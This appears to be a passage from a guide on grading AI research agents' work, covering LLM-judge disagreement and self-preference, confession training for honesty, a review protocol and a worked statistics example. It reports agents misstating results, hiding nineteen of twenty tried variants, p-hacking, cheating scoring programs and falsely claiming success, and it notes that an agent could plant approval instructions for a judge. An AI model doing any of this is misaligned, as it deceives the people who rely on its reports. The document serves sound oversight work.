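### When graders disagree

Graders with access to the same files can still reach different verdicts. In K-Bench, all three LLM judges could open the same files, and software had removed the names of the models from what they read. Even so, the top two places depend on which judge does the scoring:

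| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Average | 8.04 | 7.62 |

Sol comes first on average only because of the scores it gave as a judge. It scored the other eight models about 1.0 points lower than the other judges did, but its own work only about 0.2 points lower. Brueckner and colleagues put the difference at 0.83 points, which is twice Sol's lead over Opus 5. The same calculation gives 0.11 points for Grok 4.5, which was also both a judge and a contestant. Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second of the nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

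This looks like favouritism, but it could also happen because a model tends to apply the same standards for scientific work as an agent and as a judge. Those standards might be right, and Sol could have noticed real faults in Opus 5's work that the others missed. Nobody can tell from K-Bench, because no human scored the runs. A commissioner should still not let a model grade its own work or that of a closely related model.

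A majority vote does not fix the problem, because it mostly reflects the two more lenient judges. In 335 runs, two judges thought the user would be fully satisfied and one did not, and Sol was the dissenter in 311 of these. The judges did agree closely on the overall order of the nine models, so LLM judges are more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular paper is good enough. The judges differed most on scientific accuracy, which matters most when grading conclusions. Their accuracy scores differed by 1.47 points on average, compared with 0.59 for communication.

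Pass-or-fail results were also unstable when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 papers from *Into the Unknown*. It used the same instructions, checklist and scoring code as the benchmark's own judge, GPT-6 Astra. Claude passed 12 papers on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 papers, and Claude passed 7 of the other 8.

If both judges were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The individual checklist items give somewhat stronger evidence of a difference, since the second judge failed 5.4 percentage points fewer of them per paper (p = 0.014).

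The model may not be the only reason for the disagreements. The second judge ran in different software with different limits on which files it could open. It also graded 26 of the 30 papers only once, whereas the official verdicts combine four gradings. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think the disagreements reflect different judgements rather than noise, because the second judge was very consistent on the four papers it graded repeatedly. But a judge based on Opus 5.5 was less consistent in Lee and colleagues' larger test, so some of the disagreement could be noise. No human has decided which judge was right about the disputed items.

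These results don't clearly show that judges favor agents from their own developer. Compared with the first judge, Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its developer, but the difference between companies could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI's lead in that benchmark does not depend entirely on having an OpenAI judge.

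### Why a grader should recalculate the results

Fei and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much a grader gains from the full set of files. Three experts labelled 50 of the 800 runs using a list of 45 kinds of failure, such as claiming a result that the agent's code does not produce or describing a method that the logs show the agent never ran. Two automated graders then labelled the same runs. One read only the transcript, in a single pass. The other received the code, logs, data and reports, could run code, and had to support every problem it raised with checkable evidence, such as a log line or an exact value.

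| | Transcript only | Full files and code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' failures found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Share of reported failures that the experts confirmed | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Agreement with the experts (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The grader with the files found more failures and made fewer false accusations. Its agreement with the experts was not far below their agreement with one another, which reached 0.85 after five rounds of practice. But it also had more detailed instructions and a program that sent back weak reports, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of these advantages from the effect of access to the files. It also does not show how much the ability to run code contributed.

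The case for recalculating rests more on errors that agents' records don't reveal. Claude Fable 5's faulty completion check and the undisclosed subset of data in Bai and colleagues' example both left records that looked fine. A grader should write its own code, because it would repeat such mistakes if it trusted the records or reran the agent's scripts.

The grader can recalculate the results without repeating the whole study if the hospital requires the agent to save each model's prediction for each of the 1,000 held-out patients. The grader can then write a few lines of code to compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. This check takes seconds and would expose a wrong metric, a missing group of patients or a number from the wrong run. It does not replace a review of the code that splits the data.

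### A better judge or better evidence

Park and Choi argue from their pilot that when success depends on facts outside the text, a more capable judge is not enough, and the grader must have access to those facts. This challenges a good deal of safety research that tries to supervise AI systems by building better judges, for example by having two models debate in front of a judge. Luo and colleagues' audit supports Park and Choi, since the same LLM judge became much more accurate when it received the logs and code.

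There is also evidence that access is not enough. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' test, the LLM verifier was given the relevant entries and still accepted many misattributed numbers. The K-Bench judges could open the same files but disagreed by more than a point on accuracy. Park and Choi themselves cite a 2026 study by L. Advani in which agents falsely declared success on tasks with checkable answers, and no combination of the five judges and five prompts tested caught these declarations reliably. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by T. E. Song, which found that a reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence from the author.

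The 2025 benchmark EvilGenie found that an LLM judge was very good at noticing when coding agents cheated, and that hidden tests added little. This is another result that fits Park and Choi's view quite well, despite seeming to contradict it. Such cheating is usually visible in the code, so the judge already had the evidence.

Both sides can be right, because a grader's access limits what it can know and its ability determines how much of that it finds. Park and Choi's pilot provides little evidence about ability, since it compared only one LLM judge with a rule that accepted everything. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would have a weak judge and a strong judge each grade the same papers with and without the files.

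For someone commissioning research today, it is better to start by getting the grader access to the files than by looking for a better grader. Demanding the files is usually easier, and without them even an excellent grader can't tell whether a result came from one seed or ten. Once the grader has the files, a more capable model should make better use of them.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

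Researchers at OpenAI have tried separating the rewards within a single model instead of adding a second model. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report on its own conduct after each answer. The report, or confession, lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, states whether it followed them and mentions any doubts. During training, a grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on its answer loses no reward by admitting it.

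OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as tasks with a scoring program that is easy to cheat. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so a model with this rate that misbehaved in 10% of its responses would have hidden almost half of the misbehaviour. The training improved honesty only modestly, and OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept.

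Confessions are particularly well suited to exposing selective reporting. An agent that tried twenty versions of a model and reported one has a record of the other nineteen, and it can disclose them in a confession without weakening the paper. But an agent cannot confess to an error it has not noticed, and lenient self-verification consists largely of such errors. The grader that scores the confession in training also needs evidence of what the agent did, so the problem of access recurs.

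The hospital cannot retrain a commercial model, but it can ask the model for a similar list of shortcuts, dropped runs and doubts. Even without special training, Zhang and Li's agents gave a useful warning when asked separately whether the data supported their answer. The grader should use the list as places to look for problems, and should not treat an empty list as evidence that the analysis is sound.

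### A recommended arrangement and its costs

For the readmission study, the hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Before any runs, a person at the hospital fixes the rows of the metric table and the questions that the report must answer. The hospital commits to accepting a sound report whatever the result.
2. The agent runs the study, saves every prediction, and writes its conclusions along with a list of what it tried and left out.
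3. A model from a different company receives a copy of the files in a new session. It calculates the main results from the saved predictions before it sees the paper.
4. The grader then reads the paper and marks each main conclusion as supported, too strong, unsupported or impossible to tell. It gives the file and line behind each verdict.
5. The agent answers any objection by running an experiment, supplying a missing file or narrowing the claim. Extra reassurance in the text does not count as an answer.
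6. A person reads the main conclusions, all the disputed verdicts and a few of the undisputed ones, then decides whether to accept the report.

None of these studies tested the whole arrangement. The case is strongest for giving the grader the files. Using a different company's model is more of a precaution, since K-Bench suggests self-preference but cannot prove it. The grader should also be told to treat the agent's files only as evidence. Park and Choi point out that an agent could plant text in a file telling the judge to approve it, although they did not see this happen.

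The final decision needs a person partly because LLM graders are weakest on open questions. Lee and colleagues compared their LLM judge's verdicts with criticisms by the scientists who had set the problems. The judge always agreed with the scientists on whether a paper met its goal, which the checklist had defined in advance. It agreed with 83% of the checklist-covered criticisms about major weaknesses in general, but with only 64% of those about scientific quality and impact. These figures leave out objections that only the judge raised, so they don't measure false alarms.

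Automated grading takes much less money and time than the research itself. In K-Bench, a run cost $2.28 on average to produce, and one judge's assessment cost about 21 cents and took about two minutes. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents took about 14 hours per paper and the grading took about 28 minutes. Those graders mostly inspected files, whereas repeating a long training job could cost as much as the original. The hospital should therefore recalculate from saved predictions by default and retrain only when an important decision depends on the result.

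The larger demand is on people's time. If two LLM graders disagreed as often as the two in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' test, someone would have to settle the disagreements on about a quarter of the papers. A strict grader also delays good work, and an agent trying to satisfy it may weaken true conclusions until they are useless. The person in step 6 should therefore be able to overrule the grader in either direction and restore a claim that the evidence supports.

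Not every analysis needs all six steps. For a quick internal question, the hospital could have a second model recalculate the main number and one person compare the conclusion with the metric table. That still keeps the agent from approving its own work and takes only a few minutes.

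## A worked review of one AI-written result

In this invented example, a company has a program that sorts customers' messages by topic. The program learned from messages that people had labelled, and some of those labels are wrong, a problem known as label noise. The company asks a research agent to improve the program. The agent builds a learned filter, a small model that drops training messages whose labels look wrong, and writes that the filter "raises accuracy by 1.8 points by removing label noise, and generalises across datasets".

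That sentence makes four claims: accuracy rises, it rises by 1.8 points, the cause is the removal of wrong labels, and the same would happen with other data. The agent's files contain one dataset and five random seeds. For each seed, the agent trained the program once without the filter and once with it.

| Seed | Baseline accuracy (%) | Accuracy with filter (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
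| 1 | 71.0 | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| 2 | 72.4 | 72.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 70.6 | 71.9 | +1.3 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 71.5 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 73.0 | +1.8 |
| Mean | 71.4 | 72.1 | +0.7 |

### What the metric table shows

The 1.8-point gain is from seed 5, the best of the five seeds, so quoting it as the filter's effect is a misattribution. The mean gain is 0.70 points, and the filter made the program worse with two of the seeds.

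The reviewer can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the mean gain by hand:

1. Subtract the mean from each gain. This gives 0.4, −1.1, 0.6, −1.0 and 1.1.
2. Square these numbers and add them up, which gives 3.94. Divide by 4 (one less than the number of seeds) and take the square root. The standard deviation is 0.99 points.
3. Divide by √5 to get the standard error of the mean, 0.44 points.
4. Multiply by 2.776, which gives 1.23.
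5. The interval is 0.70 ± 1.23, or −0.5 to 1.9 points.

The multiplier in step 4 comes from the row for four degrees of freedom (one less than the number of seeds) in Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*. Using the more familiar 1.96 would make the interval about 30% too narrow, because five results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

Zero is inside the interval, so the filter may do nothing. A true gain of 1.8 is also just inside it, so the data neither refute nor support the agent's number.

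*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) reports a similar result from a real experiment comparing image classifiers trained on noisy labels with and without a small change to the training. A single run showed a gain of 1.88 points. The mean gain over three paired seeds was 1.02 points, with an interval from −1.26 to 2.25.

Du also recommends a sign-flip test. If a change has no effect, a gain of 1.1 points is as likely as a loss of 1.1, so the test tries every combination of plus and minus signs on the observed gains. For the company's filter, 8 of the 32 combinations give a mean at least as far from zero as 0.70, so p = 0.25. With five seeds, the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, even if the filter helps every time, so the test needs at least six seeds to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Du used three, so none of the gains in that study could count as significant.

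The reviewer should keep the paired calculation because the agent designed the experiment in pairs. The agent might object that treating the results as two separate groups of five gives a narrower interval, from −0.2 to 1.6, but that interval still includes zero. Pairing by seed should cancel out some of the luck, but here the seeds that suited the baseline were not the ones that suited the filter. The grader should also redo the calculation, since *Fisher-R1* (2026) found that agents can make subtle errors even in well-defined hypothesis tests.

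The interval assumes that the gains are independent and roughly normal, but five numbers are too few to confirm this. It also covers only the variation between seeds, because every run used the same test messages. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) describes a way to cover variation from both the seeds and the test data by resampling the test data many times for each seed, then pooling all the results into one interval. The company can do this without any new training if the agent saved its predictions.

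### What the reproduction command can't test

If the agent's command retrains both versions with seeds 1 to 5 and gives the same ten accuracies, the reviewer can rule out fabrication. But the command compares only "filter" with "no filter", on one dataset, so it tests neither the cause nor the claim about other datasets.

The filter removes wrong labels, but it also shrinks the training set and may drop confusing but correctly labeled messages or change how many messages there are for each topic. Any of these side effects could affect accuracy. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) already criticized this mistake, saying that researchers too often propose many changes at once without the ablations that would show which one helped.

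The missing ablation is to remove the same number of messages at random. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports this control for a method that flags suspect training examples. In 22 settings with noisy labels, removing the flagged examples raised accuracy by an average of 11.6 points, while removing the same number at random changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. On average, 93.7% of the examples the method removed had wrong labels. These results are good evidence that removing wrong labels caused the improvement. The company's agent has no such evidence, and a gain of 0.7 points is small enough that random removal might produce it.

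Filters can also fail. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) compared many ways of finding wrong labels, and a few did no better than random removal or no filtering. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), removing suspect examples never improved the model. One difficulty was that the test data contained the same errors as the training data. The company should check its own test data for this problem, because a program that learns the right topics will lose points whenever the test label is wrong.

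The files contain no evidence for or against "generalises across datasets", and even a very narrow interval would not have provided any. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of paired calculation with ten seeds, warns that a narrow interval shows stability only in the setting tested, not for another model or task.

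### What the log adds

The log shows that the agent tried twenty variants of the filter, each with the same five seeds and the same test messages, and wrote about the one with the highest mean gain. The other nineteen aren't in the paper.

Statisticians call the luck in a best-of-many result the winner's curse. The University of Washington's *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives the expected largest of 20 independent, normal errors as 1.87 standard errors. If all twenty variants were useless and their errors fit that description, a standard error of 0.44 points would give the best one an expected gain of about 0.83 points. The agent's best variant showed a gain of 0.70. Under these assumptions, the best of twenty useless variants would show a gain at least that large about 70% of the time.

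The agent then quoted the winner's best seed. The largest of five errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.99 points, so this adds about 1.15 points. Choosing the best of twenty useless variants and quoting its best seed would therefore give a headline gain of about 2.0 points on average, slightly more than the agent's 1.8.

The independence assumption is too strong, though. The agent compared all twenty variants with the same five baseline runs, so if those runs happened to score low, every variant looks better than it is. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. In their experiments, roughly half of the error variance was shared by all the candidates. If the same is true here, the expected gain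 of the best of twenty useless variants falls from 0.83 to about 0.59 points. The observed gain of 0.70 is then slightly more than expected from luck alone, but the difference is too small to mean much.

The log means that 0.70 is probably too high and that the interval of −0.5 to 1.9 is too optimistic, because the calculation assumes the agent had chosen this variant before seeing any results. The log does not prove that the filter is useless.

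This kind of selection can produce many false positives. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data from a job-support programme that had no effect and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding". The share of datasets for which agents reported a statistically significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for GPT-6-Luna. When the team ran Luna's analysis programs on new data with no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the 5% that a sound test should give. The excess false positives therefore came from choosing among sound tests after seeing the data.

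Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents did not solve the problem by correcting their own results for multiple attempts, such as the twenty here, because the list of analyses being corrected for also depends on the data. They instead rerun the whole agent on many random subsets of the data and measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when the result happens to look good. This brought Luna's false positives down to 5.1%, but it took 640 reruns per analysis. A version with 240 reruns found a real effect only about half the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

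It is simpler for the company to keep the chosen variant unchanged and test it again with new seeds and messages that the agent has never used. The new test has to be large. When Hu and Tang ran a fresh check with only 64 items, it removed the average exaggeration, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A check of that size would be too imprecise to measure a gain of 0.7.

### The conclusion the data allow

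The agent could truthfully write:

> Mean accuracy on our test messages was 72.1% with the filter and 71.4% without it (five paired seeds; mean gain 0.7 points, 95% interval −0.5 to 1.9). We chose this filter because it scored best of twenty on these same messages, so the true gain is probably smaller and may be zero. The filter may help by removing wrong labels, but we did not test this. We used only one dataset.

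The labels for its parts would be as follows. The percentages are judgements, like everything else the agent says about the future.

| Part of the conclusion | Spread | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean gain in these runs was 0.7 points | Standard deviation of 1.0 points across five paired seeds | Near certain, because the command reproduces it | Measured |
| The filter improves accuracy on new messages | Not yet measured | 60%; new seeds and unused messages would settle it | Inferred, assuming that the gain is not all luck |
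| The filter helps by removing wrong labels | No runs | 40%; a comparison with random removal would settle it | Conjectured |

There is no label for other datasets because the new version makes no claim about them.

### What the grader sees and decides

The grader, a model from another company in a new session, gets the material in stages.

| Stage | What the grader receives | What the company withholds | What the grader decides |
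|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ten accuracies, with the two methods named A and B | Which method is the filter, and everything below | The mean difference and its interval |
| 2 | The code, command, log, saved predictions and results for all twenty variants | The paper and the agent's notes on why the filter works | Whether the numbers are right, how the agent chose the variant, and which controls it ran |
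| 3 | The agent's original sentence, split into four claims | Which model wrote it, any earlier verdicts, and whether the company hopes the filter works | A verdict on each claim, with the file and line behind it |

The grader does not decide whether the company should use the filter. That depends on costs it knows nothing about.

With the log, the grader can reach a verdict on all four claims, and the agent can see which runs would change each verdict. If the log were missing, the grader should answer "impossible to tell" for the first claim.

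| Claim | Verdict | Further runs | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter raises accuracy | Too strong | The chosen variant and the baseline, with 18 new paired seeds and unused test messages | An interval entirely above zero |
| The gain is 1.8 points | Unsupported | The same runs | A mean near 1.8, reported with its interval |
| The cause is the removal of label noise | Unsupported | Random removal of the same number of messages, with the same 18 seeds; people also check a sample of the removed labels | The filter clearly beats random removal, and most of the removed labels are wrong |
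| The gain generalises across datasets | Unsupported | All three versions on several datasets chosen in advance, with no further tuning | A gain on most of the datasets and on average |

The figure of 18 seeds is based on the standard deviation of 0.99. With 18, the interval would extend about 0.5 points either way, and if the true gain is 0.7, it would exclude zero about 80% of the time. If the true gain is only half that and the rest was luck, the company would need about 65 seeds for the same 80% chance. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) is a guide to this kind of planning.

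The claim in the last row requires most of the training runs. The first three claims need 54 runs (three versions with 18 seeds each), and five more datasets would add 270. That is not unusual for a claim this broad. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) needed 630 runs to compare seven methods on nine datasets with ten seeds. If the company only wants to sort its own messages, the agent should delete "generalises across datasets".

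### Choosing checks by what is at stake

For a quick internal summary, the most useful question is how many variants the agent tried, which takes a minute to answer from a complete log.

When money is at stake, the company needs to know how much the filter will gain, and the winner's measured gain is a poor guide to that. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates this question from whether the winner beats the existing option. A filter could beat the existing option and still not gain enough to cover its cost, so the company should decide on the smallest worthwhile gain before it sees the new results.

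A publication needs more, because readers will rely on the explanation and the scope as well as the number. Registering a plan in advance helps, but it protects little if the agent could already have run the analysis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for studies that use language models as a research tool, since researchers can try a released model as often as they like. Here, the equivalent precaution is to use messages that people collect and label after the agent has fixed its plan.

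| Use | Checks to require | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quick internal summary | Mean and interval over all seeds; number of variants tried; one person compares the sentence with the table | This takes minutes and catches the 1.8, and the company can easily correct a mistake later |
| Decision with money at stake | The same, plus a rerun of the command, a separate grader, and new seeds and unused messages for the chosen variant | The company pays for the true gain, which is probably below the measured one; it can skip the test of the cause if it only needs the filter to work |
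| Publication | All of the above, plus the full log, random removal, labels on each conclusion, new data collected after the plan, and several datasets if the paper claims to generalise | Other people will build on the cause and the scope, and they can't question the agent |
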